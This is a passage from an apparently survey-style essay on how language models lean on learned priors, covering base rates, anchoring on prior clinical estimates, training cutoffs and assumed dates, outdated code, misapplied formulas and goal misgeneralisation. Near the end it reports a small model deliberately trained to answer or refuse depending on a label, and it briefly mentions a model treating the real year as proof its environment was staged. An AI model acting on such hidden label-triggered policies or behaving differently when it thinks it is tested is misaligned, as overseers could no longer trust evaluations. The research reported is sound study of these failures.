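Bayes' rule suggests how this can happen. Suppose the model's computation favours the right word by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. If the computation were perfect, the wrong word would have a likelihood of zero, and no prior could make it the more probable word.

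Zhang and colleagues tested three tasks of this kind: counting identical letters, decoding the cipher and forming a word from the first letters of other words. They tried adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" and also tried fine-tuning.

| Accuracy | Counting | Cipher | First letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
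| After fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| After fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added instruction contains no information about the letters, so the large gains in counting and first letters are good evidence that the model could already solve many of these problems but its prior interfered. The gain on the cipher is small enough that it could be due to chance.

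Fine-tuning used 2,000 to 8,000 examples, none of which contained a test answer, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It could still have learned the procedure, which makes these gains weaker evidence about what it knew beforehand. Two comparisons suggest that fine-tuning did remove the prior's influence. First, fine-tuning helped less on multiplication and on writing out a given number of letters, where nearly all correct answers are rare strings and no prior favours a wrong one. Second, when counting, the original model did well on multiples of ten and scored 0% on most other lengths. After fine-tuning, accuracy no longer peaked at multiples of ten and instead fell as the sequences got longer. The remaining errors seem to come from limited skill, since longer sequences are harder to count.

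Zhang and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the right answers from the model's internal activations. The probes scored close to 0% on answers missing from their training data. The case that the model represented the right answer internally therefore rests on the prompting and fine-tuning results.

### A model's own earlier estimate as a prior

When someone uses a model repeatedly on the same case, the prompt often includes the model's previous answer. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used intensive-care records to test how that answer affects the next one. They asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that a patient would need mechanical ventilation within 24 hours, keeping the patient's data fixed while setting the "previous" estimate in the prompt to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

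Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. In a second set of patients, where the question was whether they would need drugs to support their blood pressure, the effect was 24.5 points.

In log-odds, going from 10% to 90% is a change of 4.39, and a rise of 26 points centred on 50% is a change of about 1.07, roughly a quarter as much. A genuine prior should get more weight than that, but the earlier estimates in this experiment should have got none, because they were arbitrary numbers with no reasons attached. Using even a real earlier estimate as a prior would have counted the same measurements twice, because the model made its estimates six hours apart during the first day and the prompt already summarised the patient's measurements from the previous 24 hours.

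This dependence made the predictions less accurate. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 when the supplied estimate was misleading (90% for a patient who was not ventilated in the next 24 hours, or 10% for one who was) and 0.33 when it was in the right direction. Zeng and Zhang also gave the model its real earlier estimates. Across 4,580 assessments, this increased the error in 46% and reduced it in 30%. The average error rose for all eight models they tested this way.

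High estimates were also harder to undo. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. The difference persisted after Zeng and Zhang allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall.

Warning the model that its earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated reduced its pull by 1.3 points but slightly increased the average error. Leaving the earlier estimate out worked better. Zeng and Zhang also tried a more selective rule, which kept the model's revision only when the patient's measurements had moved in the same direction. The version they examined most closely kept the revision in under 6% of cases and was no more accurate on average than ignoring the earlier estimate.

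Qwen3-8B answered without visible reasoning and predicted poorly even without an earlier estimate, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A model that makes better use of the patient's data might rely less on an earlier estimate.

### From internal representation to answer

The "infidel" and "infield" example suggests that a model can have the right information and still give the wrong answer. Laubrock found more direct evidence of this using probes, which could tell AI texts from human ones in every model. Their typical AUROC was about 0.83 for the chat messages and at least 0.97 for the other two kinds of text. The models' own answers were often near chance, and some ranked the texts in reverse. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes, so the information the models failed to use was mostly ordinary vocabulary and style.

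Post-training made these answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. An outdated stereotype may be the reason, though Laubrock could not test this directly. Most of the post-trained models took long words and a formal style as signs of AI. That may have worked for earlier assistants but not for the current ones, which wrote casual chat messages for this study. If so, the models carried over a default about what AI text looks like, and telling them the correct base rate would not help.

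Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on the Apertus base model separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the model's own answers mostly ranked false statements above true ones. After training on example dialogues, its answers were essentially perfect too. Those dialogues included thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none that asked whether an AI had written a text.

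To find where the change took place, Laubrock copied internal activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model. From the middle of the network onward, copying activations at the question and answer cue, which follow the text, transferred the difference between the versions, while copying activations at the text itself did not. In the lower layers, the text positions sometimes mattered too, so post-training had also changed the representation of the text somewhat.

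A model's learned way of reading texts can fail in a new setting. In a further experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data of one base model. Its AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.94 on the newspaper segments and 0.84 on the textbook summaries, but fell to 0.34 on the chat messages. Some of the features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate human authorship in chats.

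Labelled examples in the prompt may not be enough to correct such a reading. Sixteen examples improved most models' performance on the chats, but the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 still ranked the chats worse than chance. This differs from a poor prior about a coin, which a few flips can largely correct.

Models can also give their own prior too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models respond when a tool or a user proposes an answer, such as a calculator reporting 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. On arithmetic, nine models gave their initial log-odds between two answers a weight between 0.20 and 0.65, whereas Bayes' rule requires 1. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Telling a model to rely less on prior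 knowledge, which helped with counting, could therefore reduce accuracy when the model's first answer was right.

Much of this evidence comes from small models that answered without reasoning first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer this way, but that modern reasoning models do far better. In a task about invented classes of protein, the reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also came close in cases that have no exact solution.

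The experimenters supplied the prior in that task, but outside such tests a model often has to supply its own. If it starts from something wrong, such as a mistaken stored belief about the current year or a familiar formula that doesn't apply to the case, doing the arithmetic properly won't correct the error.

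## The date and the facts a model assumes

People always use a language model after its training data end, because the developer still has to finish training the model, test it and release it. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5* lists the model's training cutoff as January 2026, its release date as 9 June 2026 and its retirement date as no earlier than 9 June 2027. Claude Opus 4.5 has training data up to August 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets its retirement for 22 January 2027, nearly 17 months later. A model that treats the end of its training data as the present is therefore wrong about the date from its first day of use, and the error grows until the model is retired.

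### A best guess for today's date

Suppose a developer releases a model 6 months after its cutoff, and people use it evenly over the following 12 months. If a conversation contains no clue to the date, it is equally likely to be taking place at any time between month 6 and month 18. The expected date is then

cutoff + 6 months + (12 months / 2) = cutoff + 12 months

If the training data stop at the end of December 2025, the best single guess for the current date is the end of December 2026. Half of all conversations take place in 2026 and half in 2027. None take place in 2025, the latest year the model has read about.

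Evidence can narrow the range. If a user pastes in an email dated 10 months after the cutoff, the model can rule out earlier dates, and the expected date moves to the middle of the remaining range, 14 months after the cutoff. If people use the model most heavily just after its release, the first guess should be somewhat earlier than month 12, but never earlier than month 6.

A developer can't produce this default by rescaling the model's learned odds, the way an evaluator can rescale a filter's scores. Almost none of the training text dates from after the cutoff, so the learned odds of the true date are close to zero. The model has to reason from how developers release models. A reader commenting on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, an online post about Google's Gemini models, suggests explaining to models in training that their knowledge will one day be months out of date. Without such a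 default, a true date can look suspicious, and one model has taken the year 2026 as proof that its environment was staged.

The reasoning also needs the right cutoff, which models often get wrong. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the date at which the answers suddenly got worse. For xAI's Grok 4, that date was in late 2024, which agrees with xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its answers held up until September 2023 and OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024. Adding 12 months to the cutoff Grok 4 gave would put the present at November 2024, well before the model's release in the summer of 2025.

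### Two current years in one model

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's default year in two ways. In a verb-tense task, they gave the model the words "In [year] there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" or "will". The tense-implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past forms. They also asked the model directly what year it was, in ten different wordings.

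In a test of 13 base models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, the year implied by the tense task differed from the pretraining cutoff by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for an earlier method of estimating cutoffs. The task is therefore useful for estimating a cutoff that a developer hasn't disclosed. The tense-implied year is a poor guess at today's date, because people use the model after the cutoff and most of the errors were too early. Eight of the 13 models were a year or two early, four matched the cutoff year and one was a year late. On average, the tense-implied year was about 8 months before the cutoff, which is about 20 months before the expected date in the example above.

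The tense-implied year seems to come from how often each year appears with each tense in pretraining text. The OLMo 2 models, whose developer publishes their training data, are pretrained in two stages on different text. Between the stages, the tense-implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Simple counts of these year and tense pairings in the data rose too.

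The direct question had no stable answer until post-training. At the end of pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across wordings of the question. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the same model answered 2023 for every wording. Van Adrichem and colleagues then fine-tuned it on altered dialogues. When they removed every dialogue that contained a year, the model still gave a single answer, 2021. When they shifted all the years in the dialogues by a fixed amount, the answer shifted by the same amount, give or take a year. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer consistently, and the years in the dialogues largely determined the answer it gave.

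The two tasks also rely on different mechanisms inside the network. In the larger OLMo 2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations at the year's last token that affected the choice of tense. When they copied the value along that direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the predicted tense changed to fit the first year. Models recall facts about named things in a similar way, and here the year is the thing and its tense is the fact. For the direct question, they switched off a few layers at a time and measured how much the answer changed. The layers and words that mattered varied with the phrasing of the question, and they found no consistent pathway.

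### Changing the year

If the two defaults are separate, changing one may not change the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by trying to move versions of the smaller OLMo 2 model to other years. They tried 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, with a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation), and eight target years with each of the other methods.

| Method | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
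|---|---|---|
| System prompt gives the year | Exactly right for 94.6% of targets | Exactly right for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogues with shifted years | Within 1 year for all 8 targets | Exactly right for 1 of 8, within 3 years for 3 |
| Editing the weights to change the stated year | Exactly right for all 8 | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the weights to change the tense | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within 6 years for all 8 |

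The 94.6% applies to a version fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. Without that preparation, the stated year was right for 50.7% of targets and the tense-implied year for 1.4%.

Larger models gave mixed results. With a year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both stated the right year every time. Their tenses matched for only 1.1% of targets in the 9B model and for 53.3% in the 27B model, the highest figure for any model. In Gemma 3 4B, the year implied by tense was right more often than the stated year (39.9% against 23.1%), so the stated year is not always easier to change.

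The practical problem is probably smaller than the 1.7% suggests. Most of the 351 targets are decades or centuries from the present, while a deployed model usually needs to shift its assumed date by a year or two. When the system prompt gave the year as 2029, the year implied by the small model's tenses became 2029. But its tenses over the whole range of years fitted that date much worse than they did after weight editing. On a measure of misfit where 0 is perfect, the prompted model scored 0.91 and the edited one 0.09.

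A model can therefore repeat a new fact correctly while some of its other behaviour still follows the old one. A developer who checks an update by asking for the new fact may be testing only the behaviour that was easiest to change. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are likely to have, and nobody has shown that the choice of verb after a bare phrase like "In 2026 there" affects anything a user cares about.

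In another test, closer to ordinary use, van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics or the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. Learned frequencies would be expected to produce this pattern, since text from every earlier year describes some older host or winner as the latest. After fine-tuning on dialogues, the models refused to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the current answer to 25%. The test had no version with the year in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether knowing the date would have helped.

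### A real event denied

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and flew him out of the country, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported. A few hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity blamed misinformation and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Both answers appear in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

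The chatbots that answered correctly most likely learned of the capture from a web search, since their training data ended before it happened. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. When CJR asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the different answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Marcus found the problem gone within hours and suspects that OpenAI had patched it. Both explanations could be right, since a patch could have worked by triggering a search.

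Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with a cutoff, while CJR called them a product defect because the companies advertise live search. A cutoff explains why a model doesn't know about an event, but it doesn't justify denying that the event happened. Suppose a famous event before the cutoff leaves a trace in the training data 99.9% of the time. Finding no trace is then about 1,000 times less likely if the event happened than if it didn't, which is strong evidence that it never happened. For an event after the cutoff, the training data contain no trace either way, so the lack of one shouldn't change the odds. A model that treats missing knowledge the same way in both cases will judge an unlikely event to be nearly impossible. Nobody has established that ChatGPT made this mistake, but its answer fits the pattern. Some doubt was reasonable, because foreign armies rarely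 capture sitting presidents, but a search would have resolved it.

Training models to believe the user would cause the opposite error. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. The questions included the date, but switching off web search cut accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%, so models that knew the date still needed to look up the news. The researchers also changed a detail in some questions to make the premise false. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and the worst accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Most errors on the ordinary questions came from finding the wrong source or none. When a model found the right source, it almost always answered correctly.

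### Old functions in new code

Programmers build software from libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Maintainers regularly change or replace these functions. A model that learned the old versions may keep using them and write code that no longer works. The usual remedy is to put the current documentation in the prompt.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on 11 models, using 270 updates to popular Python libraries released after the models' cutoffs. Some prompts contained only a short notice of the change, and others added the full documentation. With the notice alone, 75% of the programs made some attempt to use the update, and 43% of those ran. With the documentation, 93% did, and 66% of those ran.

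The results with the short notices are the clearest sign of an outdated default. The notice for a replaced function typically named its replacement, yet the models used the replacement only 59% of the time on average. CodeLlama-13B used it 16% of the time with the notice and 89% with the documentation.

It is less clear that old habits explain the failures that remained once the models had the documentation. The averages for each kind of update help to separate them from a lack of skill:

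| Update, with full documentation | Programs that attempted it | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Function replaced by another | 95% | 77% |
| Function changed | 87% | 58% |
| Function newly added | 97% | 64% |

More than a third of the programs that tried to use a new function failed, even though a new function has no earlier version for a model to revert to. Most of the failures with changed functions would therefore probably have occurred without outdated knowledge. Old habits may explain why the models attempted those updates less often, as Ashik and colleagues suggest, but a change to a single parameter is also easy to overlook.

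Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share of attempts that ran to about 74%. Of the 2,970 programs written under these conditions, 195 ignored the update. A language model sorted these 195 failures by cause and attributed 16.4% of them, about 32 programs or 1% of all programs, to using only the old function. Another 42.1% left out what the update required, which for a changed function can mean using it in the old way. Including these brings the share to just under 4% of all programs. Some of the 781 programs that attempted the update but crashed may also have used old parameters, but Ashik and colleagues' categories don't separate these from other wrong parameters.

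All 11 models have cutoffs in 2023 and are much weaker than current coding models, so these percentages are probably too high for today's systems. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) also found that documentation helps. Its baseline model solved 30.5% of tasks if outdated functions counted as correct, but only 22.0% if they did not. The gap of 8.5 percentage points shrank to 3.7 when the prompt included documentation for the right version.

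Another remedy is to replace outdated calls automatically after the model writes them, using a list of old functions and their successors. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that this corrects the code but leaves the old knowledge in the model. The model will keep producing outdated calls, and any missing from the list will stay in the code.

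## Formulas and rules used outside their range

Many scientific formulas are approximations that work only under certain conditions. Unlike an outdated library function, such a formula still works in most of the cases a model has seen, so it is a sensible default. Outside its range, it gives a wrong answer that can still look plausible.

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, give the example of carbon dioxide. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that results from a change such as extra carbon dioxide in the air. If the concentration rises from C₀ to C, the forcing is about

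5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

For a small rise, a straight-line formula gives nearly the same answer:

5.35 × (C − C₀)/C₀

When the concentration rises from 280 to 290 parts per million, the logarithmic formula gives 0.188 and the straight line gives 0.191. When it doubles to 560, the logarithmic formula gives 5.35 × 0.693 = 3.71, while the straight line gives 5.35, which is 44% too high. This is a covariate shift into a range where the straight-line approximation fails.

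### Three causes of the same wrong answer

A model that answers 5.35 may not have noticed that a doubling is too large for the straight line. It may have noticed but be unable to produce the logarithmic formula. Or it may have noticed, and be able to produce the right formula, but use the straight line anyway. The wrong answer is the same each time, but the causes respond differently to help:

| Cause of the error | Warning that the usual formula fails | Correct formula in the prompt |
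|---|---|---|
| The model knows the replacement but did not notice the change | Should help | Should help |
| It noticed but lacks the replacement | Should not help | Should help |
| It noticed and has the replacement, but uses the old formula | May not help | May not help |

A model can also fail to notice and lack the replacement, in which case a warning removes only one of two obstacles.

A model can do parts of a task well even when it fails to notice something essential. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise what kind of problem an office task poses without being told. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored zero on 158 tasks because it missed something essential, yet it met about 60% of the optional criteria on those tasks. It typically extracted the right data and presented them well, but analysed the wrong question.

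### Four versions of each problem

Ran and colleagues built their experiment around these distinctions. They collected 72 physical mechanisms from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields, including snowmelt, falling particles and the absorption of light, and checked the range of each standard formula against a textbook or research paper. They then wrote each problem in four closely matched versions:

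- inside the range of the standard formula
- outside that range
- outside, with a warning that the standard formula does not hold
- outside, with the correct formula stated

The standard and correct answers differed by no more than 2% inside the range and by at least 15% outside it. Every version included all the quantities needed for the correct formula. The models answered by writing short programs, which the researchers ran.

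Across 16 configurations of nine open-weight models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside the standard formula's range than inside it. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers outside the range were within 2% of the formula's value, so the models had probably used it. The rest were different mistakes, which a carried-over default may not explain.

The warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points of accuracy. Stating the correct formula closed most of the gap, bringing accuracy to between 8 points below and 14 points above its level inside the range. In most cases, then, the models needed the correct formula as well as help noticing that the original did not apply.

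Changing a familiar textbook problem might make it harder even when the usual method still works, so Ran and colleagues compared changes that made the method invalid with changes that left it valid. The first kind lowered accuracy by 12.7 points more than the second.

In another test, having the right formula available wasn't always enough. On 17 of the mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger model with 284 billion parameters, solved 23% of the problems outside the range. Giving it a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one raised this to 54%, and giving it only the right formula raised it to 97%. The model could almost always do the calculation when given the right formula, so most of its remaining errors with the handbook came from not picking that formula.

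### "The formula fails", followed by the formula

Ran and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, alongside each problem, whether the standard formula was valid. It answered "no" for 32% of the problems outside the formula's range and 6% of those inside it, so a "no" is some evidence that a problem is outside the range, with a likelihood ratio of about 5. If 1 problem in 10 were outside the range, a "no" would raise the probability from 10% to 37%. But the model failed to flag about two thirds of the problems outside the range.

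Whether the model called the standard formula valid had almost no connection with which formula it then used. Among its wrong answers outside the formula's range, 52% matched the standard formula when the model had called that formula valid, and 53% when the model had called it invalid.

This could be the third cause in the table, where a model has the right formula but does not use it, or the second, where it identifies that the standard formula fails but has no replacement. In the second case, the model must still produce a number, and the standard value may be its best guess. Asking for the verdict first, and then reminding the model of it, changed overall accuracy by less than one point in each of three models. Asking models to first recall relevant formulas raised accuracy by 11.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B but had no clear effect in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.5-9B therefore already had at least some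 of the missing formulas but needed a prompt to recall them.

A user can still benefit from the verdict even if the number that follows is wrong, unless they read only the number.

### What reinforcement learning repaired

Ran and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer and including no formula in the prompt. They counted a mechanism as learned if the model then solved at least half of its problems outside the range.

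The best predictor of success was how often the model had already solved a mechanism before training. The training method explains why. The model writes eight programs for each problem, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that group. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

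1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

The table shows this chance for Qwen3-8B and the share of mechanisms the model learned. It covers the 65 mechanisms on which the model was right less than half the time before training.

| Success rate before training | Chance of a mixed group | Mechanisms learned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Below 4% | 6 of 32 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 4% to 15% | 10 of 14 |
| 2% to 10% | 15% to 57% | 7 of 9 |
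| Above 10% | Above 57% | 10 of 10 |

For 14 mechanisms, Qwen3-8B had produced no correct answers in 1,280 attempts. Thirteen of these stayed unlearned in every run that started from the original model. When Ran and colleagues continued training on eight unlearned mechanisms, sampling each problem about ten times as often, the model learned none of them.

The rule has exceptions. Qwen3.5-9B learned the logarithmic carbon dioxide formula even though it had never answered those problems correctly before training. Repeated failures show that a formula is hard for a model to produce, but the model may still contain it.

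A few worked examples could help a model learn a formula it had previously failed to learn. Ran and colleagues chose 17 mechanisms that reinforcement learning had failed to repair and randomly assigned each one zero, one, two or four worked examples before training Qwen3-8B again. They did this twice, for a total of 34 trials. The model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 trials with examples and in none of the 8 without. The examples were programs the model had written when its prompt contained the correct formula. Training on a sentence that only stated the formula had no clear effect.

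After answer-reward training, a larger share of the remaining errors were standard-formula errors. On the mechanisms used in training, their share of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers outside the range rose from 29.8% to 74.5%. This comparison is uneven because the set of mechanisms that produced errors changed after training.

The results on mechanisms kept out of training are more informative. The share of errors that matched the standard formula's answer rose by 20 points from 31%, while accuracy outside the range rose by at most 9 points. Unless the model initially made very few errors, it must have given the standard formula's answer more often after training. This is probably because training made its calculations more reliable, so it applied the wrong formula correctly where it would previously have made a mistake in the calculation. Accuracy also improved more inside the range than outside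 it. Reviewers will find these errors harder to spot because the program runs properly and the answer is closer to the truth.

Rewarding correct answers did not improve the models' verdicts either. Ran and colleagues scored the verdicts as the share of out-of-range problems a model called invalid minus the share of in-range problems it called invalid. On the mechanisms the models learned, this score fell by 9.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 15.2 in Qwen3.5-9B.

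When Ran and colleagues added a smaller reward for a correct verdict, the models learned to judge whether a formula holds, even for mechanisms they had not trained on. The difference was 25 points higher in Qwen3-8B and 55 points higher in Qwen3.5-9B than with the answer reward alone. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those new mechanisms outside the range rose by only 2 to 9 points, whichever reward it received. It had become better at recognising that a formula fails, but this did not teach it what to use instead.

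### Models that reason first

These results come mainly from small models, or from larger ones that answered without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer). Ran and colleagues also gave two stronger models, with thinking on, 46 textbook problems altered so that the original method no longer worked. They had kept these problems out of training.

| Model | Traps solved without thinking | Traps solved with thinking |
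|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.3% | 98.6% |

*Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) judged that language models had only a limited grasp of where a given formula is valid. The strongest models no longer have this limitation on textbook problems of this kind when they reason before answering, so the failure is not a general property of language models.

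These models might not do as well on the 72 mechanisms, because Ran and colleagues did not test them there with thinking on. A model can score well on the traps and still have a gap on the mechanisms. Gemma 4 31B with thinking solved 94% of the 38 traps it was given but lost 13 points outside the range on the mechanisms, the smallest loss of any open-weight configuration. GPT-5.5 without thinking did at least as well on the traps as on the original textbook problems, but it lost 12 points on the mechanisms.

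Thinking does not prevent this failure in every model. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on the traps from 9% to 29%, but the gap between its scores on problems inside and outside the range widened from 31 to 53 points, presumably because thinking helped even more with the ordinary problems. A team that turns thinking off to save money, or uses a small model for routine calculations, should still expect this failure.

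### When "+" means subtraction

In the physics problems, a model often lacked the right rule. Researchers can eliminate that explanation for errors by creating a concept shift, in which the prompt gives the complete rules and those rules contradict what the model learned in training.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a small programming language similar to C. They gave models the language's formal rules and a program, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one variant they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In another they replaced the operators and keywords with rare symbols that have no usual meaning in programming. Both variants require the model to follow unfamiliar rules, but only in the first do those rules conflict with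 the symbols' usual meanings.

The table shows the share of 162 short programs that each model got right under one of the two notations for the rules. Llama 3.3 was told to reason step by step, and the other models do so by default.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
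| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The first five models did far worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols, which suggests that the old meanings were the cause. Misreading the rules is an unlikely explanation, because in a separate multiple-choice test most models matched the formal rules to plain-language descriptions almost perfectly, including the rules with swapped meanings. This is the clearest evidence here that models can have the right rule and still use the old one, much as some models gave too little weight to a base rate stated in the prompt.

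One lapse can spoil the whole result, so a score of 2% doesn't mean that a model ignored the new meanings 98% of the time. A model that gets each swapped operator right 95% of the time will finish a program that uses 20 of them with the correct values in only 36% of cases (0.95²⁰). Scores also depend on how the rules are written. QwQ 32B's score with swapped meanings rose from 7% to 71% when the rules were written in the other notation.

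Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.3's accuracy from 25% to 77% with the usual meanings, but with swapped meanings its accuracy went from 5% to 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the swapped meanings on short programs, but on computer-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, it scored 69% with the usual meanings, 39% with swapped meanings and 47% with new symbols. Most of that drop also occurs with new symbols, so it seems to come more from applying unfamiliar rules over a long calculation than from interference from the old meanings.

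A follow-up found the opposite order. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked open-weight models only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs, the median loss was 19 points with swapped meanings and 32 with new symbols. The programs contained five types of error, such as dividing by zero or placing a "break" command outside a loop. The swap changes the symbol involved in only one of these, division by zero, while the new symbols change four, which may explain why the new symbols caused the larger loss. Accuracy on division by zero did fall under the swap, as expected if models habitually read the symbols in the usual way.

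Models can revert in the same way on a much shorter problem. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports a test in Boolean algebra, where every quantity is true or false. The prompt redefined AB, normally "A and B", as A + B, "A or B", and asked models to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true. A GPT model and a Gemini model both answered B, which is correct only under the usual definition.

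A stated rule can also fail for reasons unrelated to habit. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), adding a decision rule to the prompt did not reliably make three models follow it. Claude Haiku often misapplied the rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely did, but it applied the rule to inaccurate estimates. A stronger reminder of the rule would not address either problem.

### Earlier experiments with goals

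Researchers first studied a similar failure in agents that play simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

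In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added to the definition the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes cases where it lacks the skill. They also found an example in the language model Gopher. In each of the ten worked dialogues in its prompt, the model asked the user for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

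Later work has looked for training methods that reduce goal misgeneralisation and ways to predict it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises average reward, so an agent can do well while failing in rare situations. The alternative minimises the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately achieves the first objective, but not when it approximately achieves the second. In simple grid worlds, methods based on the second objective were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

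In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than 100 maze agents, most of them on two goals, one after the other. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that no longer earned a reward. A simple model of the training history predicted much of what the agents would pursue in new mazes.

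Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a comparable failure into a small language model. They taught it to act as either "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or "Bob", who did the reverse. The model initially chose each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on the A questions then taught it to act as Alice, which raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

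In a version with years as labels, training on 2025 tasks left performance low on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. Because Barzdukas and colleagues built these models to fail, the results show that such a failure is possible but not how often it arises in ordinary training. If it did arise, a developer who retrained a model on each year's tasks would see good results every time, while the model kept failing on the next year's tasks.

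## Real systems taken for a simulation

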